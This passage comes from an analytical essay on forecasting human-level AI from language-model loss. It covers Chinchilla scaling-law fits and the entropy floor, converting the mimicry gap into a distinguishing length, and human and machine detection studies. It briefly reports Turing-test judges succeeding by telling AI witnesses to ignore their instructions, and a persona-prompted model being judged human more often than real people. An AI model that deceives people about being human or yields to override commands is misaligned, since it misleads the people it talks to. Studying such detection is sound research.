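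The new floor was 0.12 nats higher than the original. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the main cause was averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting small numbers made the search program stop before it reached the best fit. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set.

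For Chinchilla, with $N$ = 70 billion parameters and $D$ = 1.4 trillion tokens, the fits give these values in nats per token:

| | Original fit, as published | Original fit, unrounded | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor $E$ | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty $B/D^{\beta}$ | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Mimicry gap | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
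| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the gap between the predicted loss and the floor is more than a third smaller in the replication, at about 0.16 nats instead of 0.25. Almost all of that difference comes from the data penalty. In the replication, the loss falls faster as data increases and levels off sooner, so the floor accounts for more of the remaining loss.

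The replication gives the better estimate. It fits 90% of the reconstructed runs more closely than the published formula does, and it implies that developers should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did. The original fit implied about 70, which contradicted the two other methods in the same paper. But the replication's estimate of the lowest possible loss has a standard error of 0.03, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.76 to 1.88. If Chinchilla's loss was 1.97, its gap was between 0.10 and 0.22 nats. This uncertainty also affects any forecast of the computation needed to reach a smaller gap.

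This interval assumes that the formula is right. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results as models grew, which makes projections from small models differ from projections from large ones, but they left the bend out of the fit. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on several collections of training runs. On one collection, both fit the data almost perfectly, with $R^2$ values of 0.995 and 0.998, but the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large when extrapolating to bigger models. Estimating the floor requires extrapolating to infinite size, so two formulas that fit existing models about equally well can still give different estimates.

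*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's recommended split of computation between model size and data is robust to changes in the inputs to the analysis. This helps little in estimating the lowest possible loss, because the recommended split does not depend on that value. Adding the same constant to every possible model's loss does not change which model is best.

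### Whether the fitted floor is the entropy

When Barnett presented the 2023 method, a reader objected that $E$ need not be related to the entropy of text. The reader argued that $E$ is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit, and that another architecture could approach a different loss.

Barnett accepted much of this but replied that one can define the entropy of a language as the limit reached by predictors of ever greater capacity, so $E$ should match the entropy if the models can represent a wide enough range of distributions. Barnett conceded that real models probably would not achieve this, partly because of their limited context, but saw no fundamental problem with treating $E$ as the entropy of whichever distribution the models learn, as long as the range they can represent is wide enough.

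One experiment by Henighan and colleagues illustrates the objection, because the true entropy is known. They trained models on computer-generated mathematics problems and scored only the answers, which have zero entropy because each follows from its question. But on test problems harder than the training ones, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per character when loss was fitted against model size and 0.14 when it was fitted against computation. These values must reflect the models and their training, perhaps because the models did not learn methods that carry over to harder problems. A well-fitted constant can therefore be higher than the entropy, although Chinchilla's $E$ avoids this particular problem because its training and evaluation text came from the same source.

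If $E$ is too high, the gap calculated from it is too small, and the model seems closer to human writing than it is. For example, if the architecture's limit were 0.1 nats above the true entropy, Chinchilla's gap would be 0.26 nats instead of 0.16, and scaling up the same architecture would never remove the extra 0.1.

One way to test whether the fitted constant is too high is to fit the formula to different architectures, using the same text, tokens and context. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same type of formula to diffusion models, an alternative to the usual design, and also interprets its constant as the entropy of the process that generates the data. Entropy is a property of the text, so constants fitted on the same text should agree. If they don't, all but the lowest must be too high. Even if they agree, they could all be too high, because the architectures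 might miss the same structure. A loss below the constant on text the model has not seen would show that the constant was too high.

Other estimates give a rough cross-check. Liu converts Chinchilla's $E$ = 1.69 to 0.54 bits per character by assuming 4.5 characters per token, and the same conversion puts the replication's floor at 0.58. Most of the estimates Liu collected were near 0.8, so Chinchilla's looked like an outlier, but many were only upper bounds. For example, the best compressor of a large Wikipedia sample had reached 0.86 bits per character by January 2024. One estimate that was not an upper bound, extrapolated from a compression program with ever larger codebooks, was 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The 0.60 bits per byte in Greene's test suggests that the floor is well below 0.8, at least for news. In 2026 Pachocki still described the floor as unknown.

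### Longer context lowers the floor

A predictor that sees more of the preceding text can always ignore it, so extra context never raises the lowest achievable loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets this out position by position. Let $H_n$ be the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens. A model tested on windows of $T$ tokens has an average floor of

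$$E_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=0}^{T-1} H_n, \qquad H_0 \ge H_1 \ge H_2 \ge \dots$$

Lengthening the window lowers the average entropy per token, because the added positions have entropy no higher than the earlier ones. Suppose the entropy is 3 nats for each of the first 100 tokens of a document, 2 for each of the next 900 and 1.8 after that. The floor is then 2.1 nats per token for a window of 1,000 tokens and 1.83 for a window of 10,000. This 0.27-nat difference is larger than the gap between Chinchilla's loss and its estimated floor under either fit.

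Shannon's experiment shows the same decline in people. His upper bound on the entropy of English fell from 4.03 bits per letter when people saw no earlier letters to 2.1 when they saw 14 and 1.3 when they saw 100. Much of the early improvement comes from completing words. With more text, a reader can also use the topic, the names and the author's habits. Henighan and colleagues report that language models' losses also fall with position in the text, following a power law plus a constant, so each extra page helps less than the one before.

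The effect is large enough to matter for modern models. Tan and colleagues measured a fall of 0.136 bits per byte over long scientific papers, which is nearly 0.4 nats per token at 4 bytes per token. Part of the fall may come from the model imitating the text better once it has seen more of it. But if most of it comes from a fall in the lowest possible loss, an estimate from short passages would be far too high for a model that reads whole papers, and could even exceed the model's own loss, making the calculated gap negative.

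More context does not reduce the lowest possible loss to zero. Majumdar argues that when the desired output depends on someone's subjective preferences, a task may require a lower loss than any amount of scaling and added context can reach. In such cases, Majumdar recommends redefining the task so that people handle the subjective part. In ordinary prose, a writer's choice between two equally good words is a small example of this subjectivity.

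### Code, prose and science

The floor also depends on what people are writing. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and the losses differed by more than a factor of three:

| Kind of text | Chinchilla's loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.337 |
| Legal texts | 0.476 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.504 |
| Preprints, mostly physics, mathematics and computing | 0.627 |
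| Web pages | 0.667 |
| Books | 0.675 |
| Online technical chat | 1.026 |
| Generated mathematics problems | 1.111 |

Each figure is an upper bound on the lowest possible loss for that kind of text. Much of code is easy to predict because its syntax is strict and programmers repeat the same names and patterns within a file. The mathematics problems are the hardest to predict because a program generated the numbers in the questions. Nobody could guess those numbers, although the answers follow from them.

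These losses also show why a floor estimated for one kind of text cannot be used for another. In Liu's conversion, the fitted floor for Chinchilla's training mix is 0.54 bits per character, or 0.58 with the replication. Chinchilla's losses on code, legal texts and biomedical papers are all lower, so subtracting the floor from them would give negative gaps.

Entropy can differ as much between two works in the same language as between two subjects. Kontoyiannis estimated the entropy of half a million characters each from the King James Bible, Jane Austen and James Joyce, using a method that measures how long a stretch of text has occurred earlier in the same work. The estimates were 0.92 bits per character for the Bible, which has a small vocabulary and many repetitions, 1.78 for Austen and 2.12 for Joyce. The method uses no information about English beyond the text itself, so these values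 are much higher than a modern model's loss would be, but their order is as expected. Kontoyiannis concludes that different texts are different sources, each with its own entropy, and that entropy measures how varied the wording is, not how deep the ideas are.

The difference between a model's losses on two kinds of text may not equal the difference between their lowest possible losses. Chinchilla's loss is 0.123 bits per byte higher on the preprints than on the biomedical papers. The preprints may be inherently less predictable, or Chinchilla may imitate them less well. Its training data was 45% general web pages and 30% books, and the rest came from a second web collection, news, code and Wikipedia. None of these categories was devoted to scientific papers.

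A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by training models of different sizes, scoring them on full-length scientific papers, and estimating the lowest possible loss from those results alone. Barnett wanted this kind of scaling data for the 2023 method but had none, and used the fit to Chinchilla's general mix of text instead.

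## Working out how much text is needed to tell model from human

Under the original Chinchilla fit, the mimicry gap is about 0.247 nats per token. Barnett and Besiroglu convert a gap like this into the average number of tokens a judge must read to tell the model from a human at a chosen level of confidence. They call this number k-performance, though "distinguishing length" is a plainer name. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from a human grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so the grandmaster would rarely spot the program in a single game.

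### Weighing the evidence token by token

The calculation starts with an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely people are to write each token in each context, and how likely the model is to write it. A fair coin decides whether the text comes from a person or the model. Each time the judge reads a token $x$, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a person is writing by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the human probability and $q$ the model's. Suppose the first four tokens have these probabilities:

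| Token | Human probability | Model probability | Ratio | Odds of human | Chance of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The second token cancels the first, and the third and fourth bring the judge to 90% confidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

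$$\log(\text{odds after } k \text{ tokens}) = \log(\text{starting odds}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The fair coin makes the starting odds 1 to 1, so their logarithm is zero. A judge who wants 90% confidence reads until the sum reaches $\log 9$ (2.20 nats) and answers "human", or until it falls to −2.20 and answers "model". This procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945.

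### From the gap to a length

Suppose that a person wrote the text. A judge who stops at odds of 9 to 1 is right nine times out of ten, so the sum ends at 2.20 in 90% of cases and at −2.20 in the other 10%. On average it ends at

$$0.9 \times 2.20 - 0.1 \times 2.20 = 1.76 \text{ nats}.$$

The average contribution of each token is also known: on human text, it is the mimicry gap, $D(p\|q)$. Wald's identity connects the two averages. It states that when someone adds up random steps and decides when to stop using only the steps so far, the average total equals the average number of steps times the average step. With $K$ for the number of tokens read,

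$$E[K] \times D(p\|q) = 1.76, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[K] = \frac{1.76}{D(p\|q)}.$$

A gap of 0.247 gives an average of about 7 tokens. The replication's smaller gap of 0.157 gives 11. Liu's simpler rule, $\ln 10$ divided by the gap, sets the odds at 10 to 1 and ignores the wrong verdicts. It gives 9 tokens for a gap of 0.247. A particular text may need many more tokens than the average, because the running total rises and falls before reaching a threshold.

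No person could identify a model from seven tokens, since nobody knows the probabilities that the ideal judge uses. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor $s$. They assume that a human judge moves in the same direction as the ideal judge at every token but only $1/s$ as far:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \log(\text{old odds}) + \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

They then multiply the ideal judge's length by $s$. With a slowdown of 50, Chinchilla's 7 tokens become about 360, or roughly 300 words.

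Rearranging the same formula gives the gap a model would need to pass for human over a given length. For a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens and a slowdown of 50, the gap has to be 1.76 × 50 / 10,000, or about 0.009 nats, which is 28 times smaller than 0.247.

| Slowdown factor | Distinguishing length at a gap of 0.247 (tokens) | Gap needed for 10,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 7 | 0.00018 |
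| 10 | 71 | 0.0018 |
| 50 | 356 | 0.0088 |
| 290 | 2,060 | 0.051 |

The slowdown matters as much as the gap, but its values come from judgment rather than data. Barnett and Besiroglu asked members of the Epoch team for their estimates and averaged them into a distribution with a 15th percentile of 9.85, a median of 53 (according to Liu), and an 85th percentile of 289. The last three rows of the table cover the range that Epoch's staff thought plausible, across which the required gap varies by a factor of nearly 30.

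In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett suggests another way to choose the slowdown factor. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently for the length of a tweet, but not for a short blog post, should choose a slowdown of at least 10 and less than 50, because those values make the formula match that impression. This is a weak basis for an estimate, because text can be coherent and still be easy to recognize as a model's, and because a slowdown chosen this way compensates for any error in the estimated gap. If Chinchilla's gap is 0.157, the slowdown that fits the same impression is about a third lower.

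### Texts that differ from one another

Wald's identity in its simplest form applies to independent draws, but each token in a text depends on those before it. To extend the result to text, Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a stationary ergodic process. "Stationary" means that the probabilities do not depend on where in the text one starts reading. "Ergodic" means that a single text, if long enough, has the same statistics as the whole language. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as someone with only one speech, so any two long recordings differ only in where they begin. Under these assumptions, the evidence per token approaches the mimicry gap as the text gets longer.

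Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither stationary nor ergodic. Even a very long cookery book doesn't show what a tax code is like, and a model may imitate one better than the other. Suppose that the gap is 0.4 nats for half of all documents and 0.1 for the rest. The average gap is 0.25, for which the formula gives 7 tokens. But the ideal judge needs 4.4 tokens for the first kind of document and 17.6 for the second, an average of 11. Whenever the gap varies between documents, the true average is higher than the formula's answer. Even if language were stationary and ergodic, the average gap over a long text might not hold for its first seven tokens, which are about the length of a short sentence.

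Scientific writing may fit the assumption less well than most text does. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere wonders whether texts that contain new discoveries can be ergodic at all, though he calls the assumption a reasonable approximation. A reader of Barnett's post pointed out that events outside the text influence what people write. The numbers in a physics paper, for instance, depend on what the instruments recorded. The reader argued that assuming stationarity and ergodicity may hide much of the difficulty of writing text indistinguishable from a human's, and so make forecast dates too early.

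### Rare giveaways

The figure of 1.76 nats also assumes that the evidence is only just past a threshold when the judge stops. Sempere objects that a model might be almost indistinguishable from a person most of the time but occasionally produce a giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. A giveaway like that would push the evidence far past the threshold in one step.

An extreme case shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, except that one token in every thousand is something no person would write. Its gap is −log 0.999, or 0.001 nats, and the formula gives a distinguishing length of 1,757 tokens. If a person wrote the text, the judge never sees such a token, grows slightly more confident with each token, and reaches 90% confidence after 2,197 tokens. If the model wrote it, the judge usually sees a token no person would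 write before then, and stops after 889 tokens on average. The formula is off by less than a factor of two in both cases. Sempere did not expect this assumption to cause much error, and in this example the error is small compared with the uncertainty about the slowdown.

### The loss covers only one direction

The example also exposes a more serious problem: the amount of evidence depends on who wrote the text. When the model is writing, each token $x$ turns up with probability $q(x)$, so the average evidence per token in favour of "model" is

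$$D(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This is the KL divergence from model to human, the reverse of the mimicry gap. It is infinite in the example because a single giveaway is enough to identify the model, and the formula would then give a distinguishing length of zero. Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation distinguishes the two directions, but the loss gives only $D(p\|q)$, which applies when a person wrote the text.

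A judge trying to detect a model needs the divergence from model to human. Liu acknowledges this and defines the quantity as the loss of the human at imitating the machine. Computing it requires knowing how likely a person would be to write each thing the model writes, so Liu substitutes the ordinary gap, arguing that the two should be close once the model is close to human. That is reasonable if the model and the human assign similar probabilities to every token. In the earlier example of an even choice that a model treats as 0.8 to 0.2, the gap is 0.223 nats and the divergence from model to human is 0.193. But a low loss does not guarantee such similarity, as the model with rare giveaways shows.

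Mistakes can also build on each other. Testers measure loss with human text as the context at every step, but when a model writes a whole page, its context is increasingly its own output. After one strange sentence, it has to continue from a context that no person would have written, where its loss is unknown and its next sentence may be stranger still. The evidence that a model wrote the text could therefore grow faster as the text goes on, and the measured gap would not reflect this.

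### A limit on every judge's accuracy

The loss supports a weaker guarantee that avoids these problems. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. The event can be anything a reader might check, such as "the text contradicts itself" or "this judge answers 'model'". If this distance is $V$, a judge who sees human and model texts equally often can be right at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V$ of the time.

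Pinsker's inequality limits $V$ to $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence for the whole text. For a text of $n$ tokens with an average gap of $g$ nats, $D$ is $ng$, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{ng}{2}}.$$

With a gap of 0.0001 over 1,000 tokens, $ng$ is 0.1 and $V$ is at most 0.22. No judge can then be right more than about 61% of the time, whatever their knowledge or tools. For the model with one giveaway per thousand tokens, the inequality caps accuracy over 1,000 tokens at 85%. This is close to the 82% achieved by the best possible judge, who answers "model" only after seeing a giveaway.

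Total variation distance is symmetric, so the result also covers text that the model wrote, including any compounding errors. If people never go wrong in some particular way over 1,000 tokens, a model with a gap of 0.0001 can do so in at most 22% of its texts, however bad those texts are. The inequality only requires the gap to be an average over texts of the relevant length, with each token scored in its full context. It doesn't need a slowdown factor or assume that language is stationary or ergodic.

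But the required gap is extremely small. With Chinchilla's gap of 0.247 nats, the cap on accuracy reaches 100% after eight tokens, so it sets no limit for longer texts. To keep every judge below 90% accuracy over a 10,000-token paper, the gap must be under about 0.00013 nats, nearly 70 times smaller than the 0.009 calculated with a slowdown of 50. Nobody could confirm such a small gap at present, because the replication's estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, more than 200 times as large.

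The cap also applies only to a judge who reads ordinary text. A judge who can question the model may choose prompts that rarely occur in human writing, and the average loss hardly depends on how the model handles those.

### Judges who lag and judges who err

A judge with a constant slowdown would be oddly cautious. With a slowdown of 50, a judge who reports 90% confidence has seen 50 × 2.20, or 110, nats of evidence and would almost never be wrong. Sempere objects that people could notice this, estimate their own slowdown and update faster. A sensible judge would start answering sooner after a few dozen verdicts with no mistakes.

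Barnett and Besiroglu offer a second interpretation that avoids this objection, in which the judge weighs evidence correctly but notices only a fraction of it, say one token in 50. Such a judge needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge and is right 90% of the time when 90% confident. Checking past verdicts wouldn't help, because the judge never saw the missing evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the two interpretations as equivalent. Both interpretations give similar average lengths, but they imply very different error rates.

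Sempere's other objection applies to both. People also make mistakes, such as counting something as a sign of a human author when an ideal judge would count it as a sign of a model. If a judge puts each piece of evidence on the wrong side with probability $e$, the average progress per token is multiplied by $1-2e$. At $e = 0.49$, this looks like a 50-fold slowdown. At 0.5 the judge learns nothing from any amount of text, and above 0.5 reading more makes them surer of the wrong answer. Judges who make these mistakes would be overconfident, unlike those who merely update slowly, who would be underconfident.

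People judging real articles seem to be held back more by misreading the cues than by having too little text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paired news and magazine articles of under 1,000 words with AI-written articles on the same topics. Four people who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also just over half of the human ones. They were barely better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Some expected people to write more grammatically than AI does, when the opposite is true, and took any unusual word as a sign of AI.

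### The experiment that would measure the slowdown

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers read a text written either by people or by a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and stop when they are 90% sure of the source. The experimenters reward them for answering quickly and for being well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of their answers should be right. The slowdown factor is the average length that experienced volunteers need, divided by the length the ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with several models would test Barnett and Besiroglu's prediction that the factor is constant.

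Liu doubts that the experiment would work as described, because nobody can calculate the ideal judge's odds for human text. A phrase such as "technically fork" may never appear in a collection of human writing, but its probability is not zero. Barnett and Besiroglu need only the average divergence, which they could calculate from the loss and the fitted floor, though any error in the floor would carry over to the slowdown. Liu suggests instead asking people to tell apart two language models, or one model at two randomness settings, since all the probabilities would be known. Volunteers would pay a small amount of play money for each extra character and bet on the answer when ready. This would properly measure the slowdown for telling models apart, but people may use different cues to tell a model from a person.

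In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* noted that Epoch had described the experiment without measuring the slowdown factor, and nobody appears to have published results from it since. Liu made a rough estimate from "Human or Not?", an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or an AI. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading an estimated 30 to 50 tokens. Liu converted this to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token, compared it with an estimated gap of 0.14 nats for GPT-4, and arrived at a slowdown of 5 to 14. But Liu used the log-odds of a right answer as the average evidence, without subtracting the evidence behind wrong answers. Subtracting it, as in the derivation of 1.76 nats, raises the slowdown to about 12 to 86. In any case, the game's AI partners were chatbots, and a base model's loss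 does not describe how chatbots converse.

The closest published test to Epoch's proposal is an earlier study, *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), in which university students read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing, and most then switched to text from a language model, usually a version of GPT-2 that had only been pretrained. Students chose the exact sentence of the switch 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

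Several of the results count against a constant slowdown:

- Training GPT-2 further on recipes cut its perplexity on new recipes from 8.979 to 4.781, a drop in loss of 0.63 nats per token. Even if the entropy floor were zero, the distinguishing length should have risen by 40%, and a higher floor would imply a larger rise. The students found the new recipes no harder to detect, and if anything slightly easier.
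- In a later round with GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger than the largest GPT-2, the team found no statistically significant difference in detection between the two.
- Students who received a detailed guide and extra credit for high scores improved with practice. Those who received basic instructions and a flat reward did not.
- In some passages, the text switched to a completely unrelated news article. Students averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 on these, so they often missed the switch or were late to spot it.

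The recipe result is not decisive, because the loss describes the models' full distributions and the team did not sample from those. At each step, they usually kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 40%, and discouraged repetition. But detection got harder from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest, so scale had some effect on what the students could notice.

### What recent detection tests measure

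More recent experiments have tested people and programs on much stronger models, and results range from failure to near-perfect detection. Russell and colleagues recruited five people who often used language models for writing. On the first batch of articles, these experts identified 93% of the AI-written ones and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Over five batches, which included articles that the researchers had reworded or instructed a model to make more human, the experts' majority vote was wrong on 1 of 300 articles.

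So one group of people can identify the source of a text almost perfectly while another group, reading the same text, performs near chance. One judge's accuracy can also vary from model to model. One of the five experts caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, because that expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports a similar effect with tweets. People identified the source correctly 61.2% of the time when an ordinary language model had written the AI tweets. Their accuracy fell to 53.9% when the model had been further trained on tweets, because the cues that had helped them before now misled them.

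Conversation lets judges ask for evidence, but in short tests they do not always do this well. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had people exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56% of the time.

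A slowdown cannot explain the GPT-4.5 result. A slow judge facing a good imitation would approach 50% accuracy, but these judges were right only 27% of the time, so they must have relied on misleading cues. Without the persona, the same two models won only 36% and 38% of their games. The persona instructions roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing the model, so no one could have predicted the result from the loss either.

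The judges did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few tried either. More time might also have helped, since judges were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The median conversation had 22 messages. Models passed at this length too, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, but even these conversations are far shorter than a scientific paper.

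Programs have become much better than most people at judging who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models single documents, averaging 751 words, and asked who had written them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On the same 860 documents, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the slowdown fell because the judges improved.

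Barnett and Besiroglu's definition allows the judge any tools and unlimited time, so the slowdown that matters is the best available detector's, which may keep falling. Gemini's results also give a rough lower limit on the evidence in model-written text, which the loss does not determine. Telling model text from human text as reliably as in those results takes an average of at least 8.8 nats of evidence per AI document, or about 0.01 nats per token.

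However, most of the recent tests used post-trained models, and many detectors seem to respond to the effects of post-training. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Llama-3-8B continue passages from a human-written first sentence. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram gave the base model's continuations average probabilities of 97% and 99% of being human-written. For the version trained to follow instructions, the averages were 30% and 17%.

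Success in catching chatbots is therefore weak evidence of how large a base model's mimicry gap is. The base model's text may still be easy to tell from human writing, since a detector that has learned the habits of assistants can miss other differences. Measuring the slowdown would require text sampled from base models without discarding unlikely tokens, and human or machine judges who had practised on that kind of text.

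## Deciding whether indistinguishable text would show human-level ability

Suppose someone trained a model so close to human writing that a skilled judge needed several papers to tell it from a talented scientist. It would still be an open question whether the model could do the scientist's research. Barnett and Besiroglu call it a fundamental assumption of their method that it could. Spelled out, the argument is:

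1. A skilled judge cannot tell the model's papers from the scientist's, even after reading several.
2. If the model's papers were worse as science, the judge could use their flaws to tell them apart.
3. So the model's papers are as good as the scientist's.
4. Nothing can reliably write papers that good without being able to do the research behind them.
5. So the model can do the scientist's research.

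The idea goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Barnett and Besiroglu also cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued in *The Turing Test Is Not a Trick* (1992) that indistinguishability is a scientific criterion, which a machine meets by having the full range of human abilities, and that the aim was never to fool anyone. Epoch's version of the test is easier to pass than Turing's because its judge only reads the text and cannot ask questions.

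The argument does not work in reverse, because a system can match or exceed human ability without imitating people. Go programs play better than people without playing like them. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, without having to pass for a human mathematician. A large mimicry gap therefore does not prove that a model lacks ability. A model may reach human-level ability while its loss is still too high for convincing imitation, so the computation needed to imitate people convincingly is an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level ability.

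In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere called the approach elegant and wondered why earlier forecasters had not thought of it. The review asked for a fuller list of assumptions and expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue to hold. But the inference from indistinguishable text to human-level ability needs at least as much scrutiny, because it could be wrong even if scaling laws held perfectly.

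### What a judge's failure guarantees

Barnett's reason for thinking that flaws would give a model away is that a judge could exploit any defect in its competence. A short calculation makes this exact. Let $a$ be the fraction of the scientist's papers that are sound and $m$ the fraction of the model's. A judge who sees equal numbers of each, and answers "human" whenever a paper is sound, is right

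$$\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12(1-m)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-m)$$

of the time. Suppose that 80% of the scientist's papers are sound and that this judge is right only 55% of the time. Then $a-m$ is 0.1, and 70% of the model's papers are sound. The same reasoning applies to any other quality that the judge can check.

The guarantee depends on how badly the judge does. If the judge is right 90% of the time, $a-m$ is 0.8, and the model never writes a sound paper. Needing several papers to reach 90% confidence is a stronger condition, but how much stronger depends on the number. An ideal judge who needs $n$ papers on average gets about $1.76/n$ nats of evidence from each, and Pinsker's inequality then limits $a-m$ to $\sqrt{0.88/n}$:

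| Papers an ideal judge needs | Evidence per paper (nats) | Share of the model's papers that must be sound, if 80% of the scientist's are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.088 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.018 | 71% |

A model that takes five papers to detect would fit Sempere's description of one that takes "multiple papers", yet its papers could be sound less than half as often as the scientist's. A judge with a slowdown of 50 who needs 100 papers is equivalent to an ideal judge who needs two, so the guarantee falls to 14%.

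Whether a text passes as human depends on who judges it, and real judges vary a great deal. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on recognizing AI-written text, describes one in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Fooling those lecturers would show very little. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. The best AI judges were almost perfect, while a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized every human proposal but only 67% of the AI ones.

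The judge also needs to be good at finding scientific flaws, because a model could hide its stylistic habits and still be wrong. Some of the patterns that distinguish AI-generated papers do seem to reflect flaws in the work. *Science or Slop?* (2026) identifies AI-generated papers by patterns that run across a whole paper. One measure, based on references between sections, caught 65% of the AI papers at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. Binoculars, an existing detector, caught 24%. Human-written papers with more of these patterns also received lower ratings from their reviewers, including for soundness.

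### Fifty wrong steps in ten thousand tokens

The loss averages over every token in a paper, and most of those tokens have little to do with whether the science is right. Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 are decisive, such as a sign in an equation, the choice of a control group or the word "not", and a model imitates the scientist perfectly on all the others. At each decisive token, the scientist writes the right thing 99% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 13.4%. The logarithm of the ratio is 2 nats, so the 50 tokens add 100 nats in total, or 0.01 nats per token when averaged over the paper.

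With a slowdown of 50, the largest gap allowed for a paper of this length was about 0.009 nats, so this model comes very close to passing. But when it writes its own papers, it gets about 43 of the 50 decisive tokens wrong, while the scientist gets all 50 right in about 60% of papers.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers a common type of transformer, the standard design for language models. If such a model can confidently copy one pattern at every length, it must copy some other long strings wrongly, even as its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. For example, a model that copies long rows of zeros may fail on a row of zeros that ends in a one. The longer the row, the less the final digit changes the model's internal state, until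 the model writes a zero there too. The mistake adds a limited number of nats to the total loss, which becomes negligible when divided by the length of the row. The paper reports the same trend, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The best reply is that an expert judge pays more attention to some tokens than to others. A referee checks the signs and the control group first, and would reject the model's papers long before considering its choice of prepositions. A model that makes 43 serious mistakes per paper is therefore easy to tell from the scientist. The original argument still holds, because it concerned a judge who fails to tell the two apart. But we cannot infer that failure from a low average loss without assuming the same slowdown for every token. The much stricter limit from Pinsker's inequality, 0.00013 nats per token, does rule this model out, because it allows only 1.3 nats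 for the whole paper, which is less than one decisive mistake adds.

A tester can also score the decisive tokens separately. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a test in which a model must find a value in a long document and repeat it. Most of the answer is set wording, and the loss on that wording was almost unrelated to accuracy, but the loss on the value itself tracked accuracy closely. For ordinary text, Fang and colleagues selected tokens that became much easier to predict when a model saw the full document instead of only a short stretch before the token. In a collection of government reports, seeing the full document lowered the loss by more than 2 nats on fewer than 10% of tokens. Perplexity on the selected tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a set of long-document tasks, while perplexity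 on all tokens had no correlation with them.

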